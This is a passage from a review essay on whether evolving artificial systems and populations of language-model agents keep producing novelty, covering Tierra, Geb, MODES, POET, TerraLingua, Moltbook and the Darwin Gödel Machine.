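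The evidence for learnability is reasonable. As training went on, the agent generally did better, and so had lower regret, with a fixed set of test teammates it had never trained with. The system did not generate these teammates, so they are only a proxy for its future artifacts.

The case for novelty is much weaker. *ROTATE* treats novelty as guaranteed because the system trains each new teammate to maximise the current agent's regret. But the novelty condition is about an agent that has stopped learning. If the next teammate gave that agent the highest regret possible, no later teammate could give it more, and the condition would fail immediately. The condition might still hold in practice, because the training is imperfect and also rewards teammates for being competent, but that has to be measured.

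The regret figures in *ROTATE* don't settle the question. The highest regret in each round fell over time in most tasks, and in one kitchen it stayed below zero after the eighth round, which means the supposedly ideal partner was doing worse than the agent. Falling regret is compatible with the definition, since the agent was improving throughout, but regret would also fall if the system were running out of difficult teammates.

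A direct test would be to save a copy of the agent after every round and pair each copy with every later teammate, which takes 190 pairings for 20 rounds. If the system is open-ended over that period, each copy's regret should keep reaching new highs with later teammates, and regret with any given teammate should be lower for later copies than for earlier ones.

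## Can an evolving population be shown to keep producing new things?

In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated world of short programs that copy themselves in a computer's memory. The programs compete for memory and processor time, and random errors change the copies. Ray gave them no goal or score, so a program succeeds only by leaving more copies than its rivals. Parasites evolved that used other programs' code to copy themselves, and then hosts evolved that could resist them. Eventually, though, the programs stopped producing anything new. Most other artificial evolutionary systems also reach a plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

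Two simpler worlds suggest why. Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, studied Evita, a relative of Tierra without parasites. Programs in Evita affect each other only by taking up space, so the only way to do better is to copy faster. Nearly all the big gains in speed came at the start, after which the population drifted among programs that copied equally well. In the other world, Bugs, simulated agents feed on blocks of nine squares, and agents that follow a longer circuit around a block leave room for more of their own kind. The population made about three major innovations in the first fifth of the run and then drifted too. It had apparently run out of gene combinations that made a difference, although most of the more than 10³¹ possible combinations remained untried.

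Bedau and colleagues suspect that natural evolution avoids this because new organisms create opportunities for others, as a tree does for the insects that live on it. To compare artificial worlds with nature, they needed a measure that worked for both.

### Counting what persists

Their method follows the history of components, which can be genes, whole genotypes (an organism's complete set of genes) or species. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give each component an activity count:

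aᵢ(t) = the number of time steps up to t in which component i has existed

The count is zero if the component doesn't exist at time t. A useful component tends to survive, so a high count is some evidence that the component is useful. Diversity is the number of components present, total activity is the sum of their counts, and mean activity is the total divided by the diversity.

Suppose gene A exists at steps 1 to 4, gene B at steps 1 and 2, and gene C at steps 3 and 4. At step 4 their counts are 4, 0 and 2, so the total is 6, the diversity is 2 and the mean is 3. If A and C both survive to step 5, the total rises to 8 and the mean to 4, although nothing new has appeared.

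Bedau and colleagues therefore also measure new activity. They choose a narrow range of counts, just high enough to suggest that a component is useful. They then add up the counts in that range and divide by the diversity. If the range is 2 to 3, gene C contributes at steps 4 and 5. By step 6 its count is 4, so new activity is zero unless another gene's count is in the range.

### A shadow without selection

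A useless gene can also survive by luck. To find out how often this happens, Bedau and colleagues run a second population, the neutral shadow, alongside the real one. Whenever an organism is born in the real population, a random member of the shadow reproduces, and whenever an organism dies there, a random member of the shadow dies. The mutation rate is the same in both. Genes in the shadow persist only by chance, so subtracting the shadow's activity from the real population's leaves the part due to selection.

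Bedau and colleagues then sort systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

"Unbounded" has a stricter meaning here than in ordinary use. The highest value so far, divided by the time elapsed, must not shrink towards zero. Diversity equal to the square root of time would eventually pass any limit, but it would count as bounded because the ratio falls to 0.001 after a million steps and 0.000001 after a trillion. Sigaud and colleagues' test for open-endedness, by contrast, accepts growth as slow as a logarithm.

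### Simulations and the fossil record

Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to two fossil catalogues, one with 7,111 families of organisms and the other with 3,358 families of marine animals. From the Cambrian period onwards, diversity rose despite several mass extinctions, new families kept appearing, and mean activity levelled off, which put the fossil record in class 3.

No run of Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate, got beyond class 2. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, how often agents interacted, and how many resources they used up to stay alive. One genotype at a time filled the world when there was almost no mutation. With extremely frequent mutation, nearly every child differed from its parent, and no genotype lasted long enough to prove useful. Class 2 appeared at intermediate mutation rates when agents interacted often and needed fairly large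 amounts of resources to live. Standish reports in *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* that Tierra didn't reach the top class either.

The contrast with nature is less certain than the classes suggest. The fossil record has no shadow to compare against, so Bedau and colleagues assume that any family successful enough to leave fossils must have been well adapted. Recent rocks also supply more fossils than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. Standish roughly estimates that one supercontinent breaking into six equal, isolated continents would multiply diversity by about 3.5, and that this could explain a significant part of the growth since the Permian period. Geography could therefore have produced some of the rise without evolution having any special ability to keep innovating.

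Bedau and colleagues also noticed that the fossil curve for total activity looks like the early part of the Bugs curve, before Bugs stalled. The half a billion years of growth in the fossil record therefore don't rule out a ceiling that life hasn't reached yet.

### Geb passes the test

Geb, created by Alastair Channon, is a world of up to 400 agents on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. An agent's genes are a string of bits that encode rules for growing a small neural network. The network receives signals from nearby agents and determines whether the agent turns, moves forward, mates with the agent in front or kills it. There is no food and no score, so an agent's success depends on what the others do.

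*Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) treated Geb's growth rules as components, counting only those an agent used and ignoring some details that rarely mattered. The typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Total and mean activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive, which made Geb the first self-contained artificial system to pass the test. Three of the 20 runs went wrong. Two populations effectively died out, and the third ended up with agents that only turned and tried to kill.

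Geb and the fossil record passed in different ways. The number of fossil families grew while their average persistence levelled off. In Geb, the average persistence of the rules grew while the number in use stayed bounded, partly because Channon had limited each network to 20 neurons. Bedau and colleagues had mentioned this pattern as a possibility in a footnote but had never seen it, so Channon added it to class 3 as a separate case.

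Channon then criticised the test because one component that never disappears can make mean activity rise forever. Suppose five components have counts of 1,000, 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the mean is 201.6 and the median is 2. A thousand steps later, the first has survived and newcomers with the same counts have replaced the other four. The mean is now 401.6, but the median is still 2. When Channon used the median and subtracted the shadow's activity, Geb's growth looked bounded. That result was also hard to trust, because over millions of steps the shadow population had drifted so far from the real one that it was no longer a fair control.

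In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), Channon fixed this by resetting the shadow to match the real population every 1,000 steps. At each check, a rule gained a point if it had survived only in the real run and lost one if it had survived only in the shadow. A useless rule's score should fall as often as it rises, so the lowest score in a run shows roughly how high a score can get by chance. No score fell as low as −30, so Channon counted a rule as useful once its score reached 30. In a typical run, median activity now kept rising and new activity was positive. Five of the 20 new runs failed, three by extinction and two because the only remaining species stopped reproducing.

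### What did Geb show?

Some researchers doubt that passing the activity test means much. *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (Maley, 1999) reported that toy models could reach unbounded activity and, because the models were so unimpressive, concluded that the statistics must be missing something. Channon rejects the example because one of the models had less new activity than its shadow, another had lower mean activity, and Maley had stopped both while they were still in their early growth.

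In 2005, Stout and Spector tried harder to produce a false pass on the test. They applied it to populations that only drifted, populations with a fixed goal, and populations whose goal changed at regular intervals. None passed Channon's corrected version, which is fairly good evidence that a dull system can't pass easily.

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues raise a more serious problem in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), which is that the median can also rise forever if just over half of the components are permanent. With counts of 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 2 and 1, for example, the median is 1,000 and will keep growing as long as the first three components survive. Median activity could therefore keep rising in a stable ecosystem where selection only preserves most of what is already there.

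It is also unclear how different Geb's new rules were from its old ones. Several rules can have the same effect on an agent's network, and Channon found that the number of these equivalents grew during a run. Some of the new activity may have come from old rules in a new form. Channon replies that equivalents alone could not make total activity grow without limit, since only a finite number can be in use at once and a rule loses its count when it disappears. He is right about that, but a permanent majority of old rules together with a steady supply of new equivalents might still satisfy the statistics.

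Channon concedes that checking for novelty directly, by looking at what the agents do, becomes impossible in practice as the networks get more complicated. The statistics indicate that useful new rules kept appearing in Geb, but nobody can describe the behaviours those rules produced.

*A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (Channon, 2024) adds a test of complexity. Because computer memory is finite, every run has limits on population and network size. A researcher raises these limits and checks whether the most complex agents become more complex. In Geb they did, but their complexity grew only in proportion to the logarithm of the limits. Channon estimates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion, with up to 160 million neurons per agent, would produce at most about 53 active genes in an agent. By comparison, a nematode worm has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

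### Keeping only what has descendants

Dolson and colleagues think open-endedness comes in degrees, so their MODES toolbox replaces the classes with separate measures. It also replaces the shadow, which is hard to build because a researcher has to find every point where selection acts. MODES instead keeps only components whose descendants are still present a set number of generations later. This removes most harmful variants because they die out quickly.

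The toolbox then calculates four numbers from what is left:

- Change is the number of components that were not in the previous filtered set.
- Novelty is the number that were not in any earlier filtered set.
- Complexity is the amount of useful information in the most complex component, such as the number of places in its genome that affect its success.
- Ecology is the Shannon entropy of the set, which is higher when there are more kinds and they are more equally common.

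Suppose the filter leaves A and B at the first check, B and C at the second, and A, C and D at the third. At the third check, change is 2, because A and D were absent from the second, but novelty is only 1, because A had appeared at the first check. If A makes up half of the filtered population, and C and D a quarter each, ecology is 1.5 bits. If A has 12 useful places in its genome and the others have 9 each, complexity is 12.

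If the population then alternated between having A and B and having C and D, change would stay at 2 and novelty at 0. MODES can therefore detect a population that keeps returning to earlier states, whereas a capped novelty archive may score each return as new. To do this, MODES needs a permanent record of everything that has passed the filter.

Channon objects that filtering for persistence doesn't filter for usefulness, because a harmless mutation passes if it happens to occur in a successful family. A shadow, by contrast, shows how often this happens. Dolson and colleagues can reduce the problem by ignoring parts of the genome that don't affect success, but only in systems where they can identify those parts.

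Reporting the measures separately seems wise. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) found that novelty, complexity, and adaptation were only loosely connected in an evolving population of simulated organisms. A rise in one is therefore poor evidence of a rise in the others.

### Problems that are new and solved

Some systems evolve problems as well as solutions. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes one that pairs obstacle courses with neural networks that control a two-legged walker. POET makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones, and discards those that are too easy or too hard. It ranks the rest by a novelty score like the one in novelty search, based on the five nearest neighbours among current and past courses. It also tries networks on each other's courses, since training on one course can help with another.

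POET calculates novelty from the numbers that describe a course, such as the heights of its obstacles. *Enhanced POET* (2020) instead compares how well different walkers do. If walkers A, B and C rank in that order on two courses, the courses count as similar even if they look different. A course on which C does best and A worst counts as different from both. Enhanced POET also replaces a fixed list of obstacles with terrain generated by small evolving neural networks.

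The researchers introduced ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved, to measure progress. *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022) explains that an environment counts if it is neither too easy nor too hard when it appears and some agent eventually solves it. Enhanced POET judges difficulty against every agent the run has produced so far, including those in the archive. Suppose the system makes ten courses. Four are too easy because earlier walkers can already manage them, and three are too hard. If walkers later solve two of the remaining three, ANNECS rises by 2.

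ANNECS counts only courses that have been solved, which excludes those that are unfamiliar only because they are impossible. This requirement makes ANNECS similar to Hughes and colleagues' combination of novelty and learnability, where the walkers serve as the observer.

The two versions of POET had similar ANNECS curves at first. The original's curve flattened after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's kept rising with little sign of slowing. According to the researchers, the original gradually ran out of new courses because it had only a few types of obstacle, with regular shapes. The flattening of its ANNECS curve therefore reflected real exhaustion.

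ANNECS is a running total and can never fall, so the slope of its curve matters more than its height. Even a steep curve doesn't show what kind of novelty the system is producing. A series of ever rougher hills could keep adding to the count if each required a little more skill, but every course would still be a strip of ground for a two-legged walker to cross.

### Behaviour that an isolated system could not show

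Adams and colleagues study novelty without counting useful parts. In *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (2016), they divide a row of cells, each on or off, into an "organism" and its environment. An isolated organism with w cells has only 2ʷ possible states, so if it follows a fixed rule, it must return to an earlier state within 2ʷ steps and then repeat itself.

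Their definitions compare the real organism with this isolated one:

- Unbounded evolution means that the organism's sequence of states, or of the rules it follows, does not start repeating within the time an isolated organism would need to repeat.
- Innovation means that the organism goes through a sequence of states that no isolated organism of the same size could produce under a fixed rule.

An organism with three cells has eight possible states. The sequence 000, 001, 000, 010 is an innovation, because a fixed rule would always turn 000 into the same next state. If the organism also goes more than eight steps without settling into a repeating cycle, it shows unbounded evolution.

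Adams and colleagues tested three ways of letting an organism's rule change over time. The rule could depend on the states of both the organism and its environment, on the environment alone, or on chance. All three could satisfy the definitions, but only the first still did as the systems got larger. Organisms in the first were also generally more complex than ordinary cellular automata with fixed rules, judging by how hard their patterns were to compress and how strongly small changes affected them.

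These definitions are precise but too easy to satisfy. Any outside influence that makes one state lead to two different successors produces an innovation, so a coin toss is enough. Measures of compression don't solve this, since random sequences are also hard to compress. "Unbounded" is also relative, because a finite organism and environment that together follow fixed rules must eventually repeat, even if that takes far longer than it would for the organism alone.

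López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, propose a measure that gives more weight to patterns that last. They study networks of on-off switches, which tend to settle into repeating cycles, and they treat each cycle as a kind of organism. Their score, Ω, combines the lengths of the cycles a network passes through, weighted by how long the network stays in each. It is zero if the network never leaves its first cycle. Brief disturbances add little to the score, but it doesn't measure what a cycle does.

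### Variation or a new kind?

Banzhaf and colleagues try to draw this distinction with the grades of variation, innovation and transformation. In examples Channon takes from their work, flipping one bit in a genetic algorithm is variation, adding a species to an ecosystem is innovation, and solitary organisms joining to form colonies is transformation. Tim Taylor proposed similar grades in 2019 and called them exploratory, expansive and transformational, names close to Boden's. He also stressed "door-opening" innovations, which make further innovations possible.

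To apply the grades, someone must first decide what the existing model of the system contains. A new species changes a model of an ecosystem that lists the species by name, but it is just another variation if the model only describes species as having various sizes and diets. The grades are therefore a good way to state a judgement, but they don't measure anything by themselves.

Channon's 2024 procedure instead turns the question into a count. It is meant to detect "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions", which *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) separates from major transitions, such as the origin of colonies. But the procedure counts anything that contains a newly useful component as an interesting new kind, and a slightly better version of an old gene could qualify too.

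A recent application shows how much depends on the choice of component. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the first three steps of the procedure to ToLSim, a world of agents that move, eat one another and clone themselves. They treated every value of every inherited trait as a separate gene, so a speed of 3 and a speed of 4 were two components. Over 20 runs of two million steps, total activity looked unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in the other eight. After they subtracted the activity of a shadow population, no run passed, and new activity was almost always zero.

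De Pinho and Sinapayen judged the curves by eye, and they suggest ToLSim might do better if they counted individuals or species instead of genes. But even if it had passed at the level of genes, that would have shown little about new kinds. The traits have no upper limit, so a population could keep adding "genes" just by widening its range of speeds. Under Banzhaf and colleagues' grades, each of these would count as a variation.

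The same question arises in Flow-Lenia, a world without clear individuals. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) extends Lenia, the smooth relative of the Game of Life that Kumar and colleagues searched with ASAL. In ordinary Lenia the whole world follows one rule, so creatures that need different rules can't meet. Flow-Lenia keeps the total amount of matter constant and lets matter carry part of its own rule as it moves. When matter with different rules flows into the same cell, the program picks one rule at random, favouring the one that arrived with more matter, so one species can take over the matter of another.

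This world has no set goal, and it is often unclear where one creature ends and the next begins. Plantec and colleagues chose evolutionary activity because it makes few assumptions about the system. They used it to study the basic world and two variants, one in which matter dissipates and one in which creatures need food, expecting these pressures might increase activity.

Such a measure can help show whether some rules spread and persist. However, the part of the rule that travels with the matter is a list of weights for a fixed set of sensing patterns, so every species' list has the same length but different numbers. Counting these lists would treat a minor change in one weight as a new component, and the count might not change if several creatures began to live together as a single organism.

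Bedau and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 1998 and gave a partial answer. They expected a major innovation to affect the statistics at other levels too, so counting cell types would reveal a burst of activity when multicellular life began. This is plausible and a good reason to calculate activity for genes, individuals and species in the same run. But a burst of new cell types could also occur among organisms that all remained single-celled, so someone would still have to look at the organisms to find out what had changed.

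## Do populations of language-model agents keep producing new things?

Language-model agents mostly produce text, which people and model judges can read, so new things are easier to identify in a population of these agents than in Geb. Their origin is harder to trace, because every agent starts with a model trained on much of what people have written. For example, the first constitution in a simulated world may closely resemble thousands in the training data.

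### A world with lasting texts

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world of the same name, where 20 agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. They all run on the same model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. At each step, an agent reads its personality traits, a description of its surroundings and a short memory it wrote for itself. It then chooses one action, such as moving, stealing energy or reproducing. Food supplies energy, and an agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. Children inherit their parent's personality with random changes.

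Agents can also write artifacts, texts of up to 500 tokens that can outlast their authors. Any agent that finds one can read, edit, take or destroy it. Early artifacts were mostly greetings and food locations. Late in one run, some were orders for everyone to report to a command hub, and others were manifestos for freedom.

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each new artifact with all earlier ones in the run and rates its novelty five times. The score is the average. The instructions tell the judge to ignore differences in wording and use this scale:

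- 0: repeats an existing theme, purpose or pattern
- 1: differs slightly but has no new function
- 2: adds a small variation or extension
- 3: has a distinct purpose, but a generic or predictable one
- 4: introduces a substantially new idea, mechanism or purpose
- 5: has no meaningful overlap with any earlier theme

The message "Hello, I'm alive!" scored 5 for novelty at the start of a run, when there was nothing to compare it with, and a dying agent's farewell scored 4.2 at step 208. Both messages were new to the system but would not be new compared with what people have already written.

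### Novelty and accumulation in TerraLingua

The experiment had eight conditions, with five runs of up to 3,000 steps in each. In the core condition, food was scarce and the agents were invited to choose their own goals. In other conditions, the agents had no personality traits, were not invited to choose goals, had a longer memory, were urged to be creative, or lost energy for each artifact they made. In the inert condition, agents could write artifacts but nobody could see them afterwards. The abundance condition combined plentiful food with the longer memory.

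A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, traced which earlier artifacts each new one drew on. The table gives the length of the longest chain of these links in each run, averaged over runs, and the ratio of the average run length to that figure.

| Condition | Average run | Artifacts scoring above 4.2 | Longest chain | Steps per link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 steps | 0.21% | 175 | 10 |
| Abundance | 419 steps | 1.06% | 102 | 4 |
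| Inert | 2,251 steps | 0.12% | 51 | 44 |

Most artifacts scored 0. In a core run with 1,000 artifacts, about two would score above 4.2. *TerraLingua* pools the scores over whole runs, so they don't directly show how novelty changed over time. It does report that routine messages soon became repetitive.

Pooling also makes the conditions hard to compare. The first artifact of almost any kind scores well, and a population that dies early has less time to add repeats. This may explain part of the high share under abundance, but it can't explain all of it, because runs in which agents were urged to be creative lasted only 108 steps on average and had a share of 0.19%.

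The core condition in *TerraLingua* produced long chains, but its runs lasted four times as long as those under abundance, where chains grew faster. This weakens the paper's interpretation of the core chains as evidence of a culture that builds on itself, and of the novelty under abundance as closer to noise. The contrast with the inert condition remains after adjusting for run length, which is fairly good evidence that agents built on artifacts they could read. The chains of 51 in the inert condition must have come from messages and memories, or from mistakes by the model that traced them.

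The only measure plotted over time is text complexity, based on vocabulary, sentence structure, predictability and compressed size. Complexity grew or settled at a higher level where agents could reuse artifacts. This is weak evidence of continuing novelty, because a survival guide can get longer and more elaborate without containing a new idea.

### Semantic collapse

Semantic collapse means that a system's outputs drift towards the same few themes, even if the wording keeps changing. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) looked for it by having three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no human input, topic or goal. They ran this three times with each of five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, and computed an embedding of the text from every ten rounds.

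The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the embeddings of the last 500 rounds were on average only 0.19 away from those of the first ten, on a scale where 0 means that the embeddings point in the same direction. Reddit discussions of the same topics and length moved an average of 0.14 further from their starting points than the agents' discussions did.

Distance from the start is an imperfect measure, since a conversation could keep reaching new subjects that are all equally far from the first one. So Kong and colleagues also computed the Vendi score, which is the effective number of different items, and divided it by the total number of items. This ratio fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds. The evidence that these conversations stayed within a narrow range is therefore stronger than the evidence that the range kept shrinking.

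None of the 13 kinds of intervention tested reliably helped. One was raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Raising it from 0 to 2 made one model, Phi-4, use a vocabulary about 36 times as large, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more diverse made separate runs less alike, but only because each run repeated different nonsense.

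A single model talking to itself levelled off in a similar way, so interaction alone can't be the cause. Mixing models from different families didn't prevent the levelling off, but most conditions had only three runs per model, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The agents also had no task and nothing outside the conversation to test their ideas against, whereas AlphaEvolve has an evaluator.

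### Three measures on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. People set up the agents and can change their instructions and reading material at any time. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents over nearly five months. They analysed the 30,076 agents that had written at least ten times, at regular intervals and without long breaks, a pattern that suggests a program was posting.

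For each agent and week, they calculated three averages from embeddings, counting comments as posts:

- Variety is the average distance between pairs of the agent's own posts.
- Distance from peers is the average distance from each of its posts to the nearest posts by five other agents that week.
- Distance from human writing is calculated in the same way, but with Reddit posts from the same month.

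Distance from peers is essentially the archive novelty score with five nearest neighbours, but the reference set is other agents' posts from that week. Suppose an agent writes three posts, each at an average distance of 0.3 from its nearest neighbours. If five other agents then copy one of those posts, the agent's distance from peers falls to (0 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.2, while its variety stays the same.

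| | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Distance from peers | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Distance from human writing | 0.47 | 0.43 |

For scale, two unrelated posts by different Reddit users are about 0.89 apart. A Reddit user's peers are other people, so the last two figures in the Reddit column measure the same thing. The last one is lower because it uses a larger pool of posts, so the nearest posts are closer.

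Over an agent's first four weeks, its variety fell by an average of 0.013 a week and its distance from peers by 0.002. Neither measure fell among Reddit users. Agents that had been active for longer were also less varied than newer ones in the same week, so a platform-wide change can't explain the fall in variety. The evidence that agents became more alike is much weaker. Among the 2,612 agents that Lai and colleagues could follow for at least four weeks, 65% became less varied, but only 45% moved closer to their peers.

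About 12.7% of agents ranked in the top fifth for both variety and distance from peers, but these rankings only compare agents with one another. Among the agents tracked for the comparison with Reddit, even the most varied did not reach the median variety of Reddit users in any week. Part of this gap may reflect the agents' jobs, since an agent set up by its owner to discuss one subject will score low on variety however inventive it is.

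### What the owners did

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. Of the owners whose agents had above-median variety, 69% named originality among the qualities they judged their agent by, compared with 39% of the others. The two groups were about equally likely to notice repetition on the platform and to change their agents' setup. In their latest change, however, 39% of the owners with more varied agents had adjusted the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6% of the others, who more often adjusted the agent's memory.

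One owner had long conversations with an agent about books and personal experience, and said, "I gave my agent a library card." That agent was more varied than almost 99% of the others. Another owner set up an agent to discuss whether people could afford food, then widened its subject to finance when its replies became repetitive. An artist gave an agent material on theology, an invented religion and the biology of slugs, and advised others to "feed it something that is not about AI". An owner who used an agent mainly for promotion "didn't really care too much about what it was saying", and that agent's variety was in the bottom quarter.

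Agents with broad but familiar material, such as history and markets, wrote highly varied posts but were only average in how much they differed from their peers. The agents that stood out from their peers had more unusual material. In communities with more of these agents, the other agents' posts were also slightly more varied, but the link was statistically clear in only two of six versions of the analysis.

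These are associations in small samples, and the researchers picked many of the interviewees because their agents scored high. Moltbook also doesn't record whether an owner wrote a post. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) used the timing of posts to identify agents that people were operating by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the platform restarted, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. The paper traced the platform's talk of AI consciousness to agents with clear signs of human involvement. Lai and colleagues excluded agents with irregular timing, but this wouldn't exclude an agent whose owner wrote posts for a program to publish on schedule.

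### How alike are different models?

Moltbook's agents run on various models, but that doesn't guarantee variety in what they write, because different models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

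These numbers need a better baseline, because any two answers to one request share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. The pairs in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains after accounting for this baseline. Nobody has collected people's answers to the same requests, so it is unclear whether those answers would be more varied.

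Schaeffer and colleagues also used a language model to label 750 metaphors for time, written by 15 models, according to what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them. This is an extreme case, since time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics they tested. They could also raise measured diversity by changing the prompt. Still, a population running on ten models may have far fewer than ten independent sources of ideas.

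### Control runs that would separate the sources

Researchers could run many separate worlds with the same base model and count the ideas that appear in most of them. Those ideas probably come from the model and its instructions, not from one population's history. *TerraLingua* has five runs per condition, but its judge compared artifacts only within a run, so the same idea could score 5 for novelty in every run.

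The inert condition is the closest to Bedau and colleagues' neutral shadow, since its artifacts exist but can't influence the agents. It also gives the agents less to read, which may be why those populations lasted longest. A closer control would show agents artifacts from a different run, so they would read a similar amount but nothing from their own population's past.

The effect of food is easier to isolate because the abundance and long-memory conditions differ only in food supply. With scarce food, runs lasted 755 steps on average and the longest chains reached 200 links, again about one link every four steps. Food therefore seems to have affected how long populations survived more than how quickly they built on earlier artifacts.

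Researchers could measure the owners' contribution on Moltbook by running a copy of each agent with the same model and starting instructions but no further help from its owner. An experiment with 879 people and GPT-4o by Shiiku and colleagues (2025), which Lai and colleagues describe, gives some idea of what to expect. AI-only networks started out creative but became less diverse, while networks that mixed people and AI stayed creative and had the highest diversity. The people may have contributed judgement, or just material that the model would not have produced. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could add networks in which the model receives random passages from books instead of human contributions.

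## How new is what self-rewriting coding agents produce?

Coding agents that rewrite themselves leave a better record than the agents on Moltbook. The system stores each version's code, parent and test results, so researchers can see what changed and compare it with what programmers were already doing. The best-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version tests each change instead.

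### One round of self-modification

The system starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment) and a short program around it. The program gives the model a tool for running commands and a tool for viewing or overwriting whole files. Only the program changes from one agent to the next. Each of the 80 rounds has four steps:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive.
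2. It usually picks a task that the parent failed. A second model, o1, reads the log of that attempt and proposes one general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make the improvement. The edited copy is its child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child can therefore enter the archive with a low score, or with behaviour identical to its parent's. Any preference for novelty has to come from the choice of parents, where each agent has the weight

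σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

Here s is the agent's score, c is its number of working children, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. At s = 0.5 the numerator is σ(0) = 0.5, so the weight is 0.5 with no children, 0.25 with one and 0.1 with four.

Zhang and colleagues call the factor 1/(1 + c) a "novelty bonus", but it depends only on c, the number of children an agent has, and not on behaviour. Suppose an agent with a score of 0.5 produces its fourth child by adding a comment to its code, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. The parent's weight drops to 0.1, while the child, with the same score and no children, gets 0.5. The system is now five times as likely to build on the copy as on the original. A novelty score based on distance to the nearest neighbour in behaviour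 would give the copy zero. The bonus usefully spreads the search across the archive, but it favours agents with few children whether or not they behave unusually.

### The gains and what they depended on

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python software projects. The best agent solved 50% of the tasks it was tested on, compared with 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

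| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. The evidence that self-modification mattered is weaker, because each version of the system had only one run on SWE-bench, where a run of the full system cost about $22,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

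The 38.0% in the table comes from the 50 tasks that the system used to choose between agents. The same agent solved 30.7% of the whole benchmark, so some of its apparent gain was probably luck on those tasks.

### Known techniques in new code

The best SWE-bench agent's code records what its ancestors changed. One change made the agent start again, up to a total of three attempts, if its proposed fix was empty or altered only test files. Another let the editing tool show a chosen range of lines. Later changes let the agent replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file, make several attempts at a task, use another model to pick the best one, and take earlier attempts into account.

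Programmers were already using these techniques. SWE-agent, a human-designed coding agent from 2024, displayed files in sections and edited ranges of lines. The editing tool that Anthropic released for Claude in October 2024 could show a range of lines and replace a piece of text. Reflexion, a method from 2023, gave an agent notes on its failed attempts before it tried again. In 2022, AlphaCode generated many programs and chose among them.

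The starting agent lacked these features because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept it simple. Its instructions pointed to some of what was missing. They described the editing tool as unable to view or edit part of a file, and the command tool's description included instructions for displaying lines 10 to 25. The designers may also have prompted the check for empty fixes. When at least 10% of a parent's attempts had produced an empty fix, the system had a 25% chance of setting "solve empty patches" as the goal instead of a failed task.

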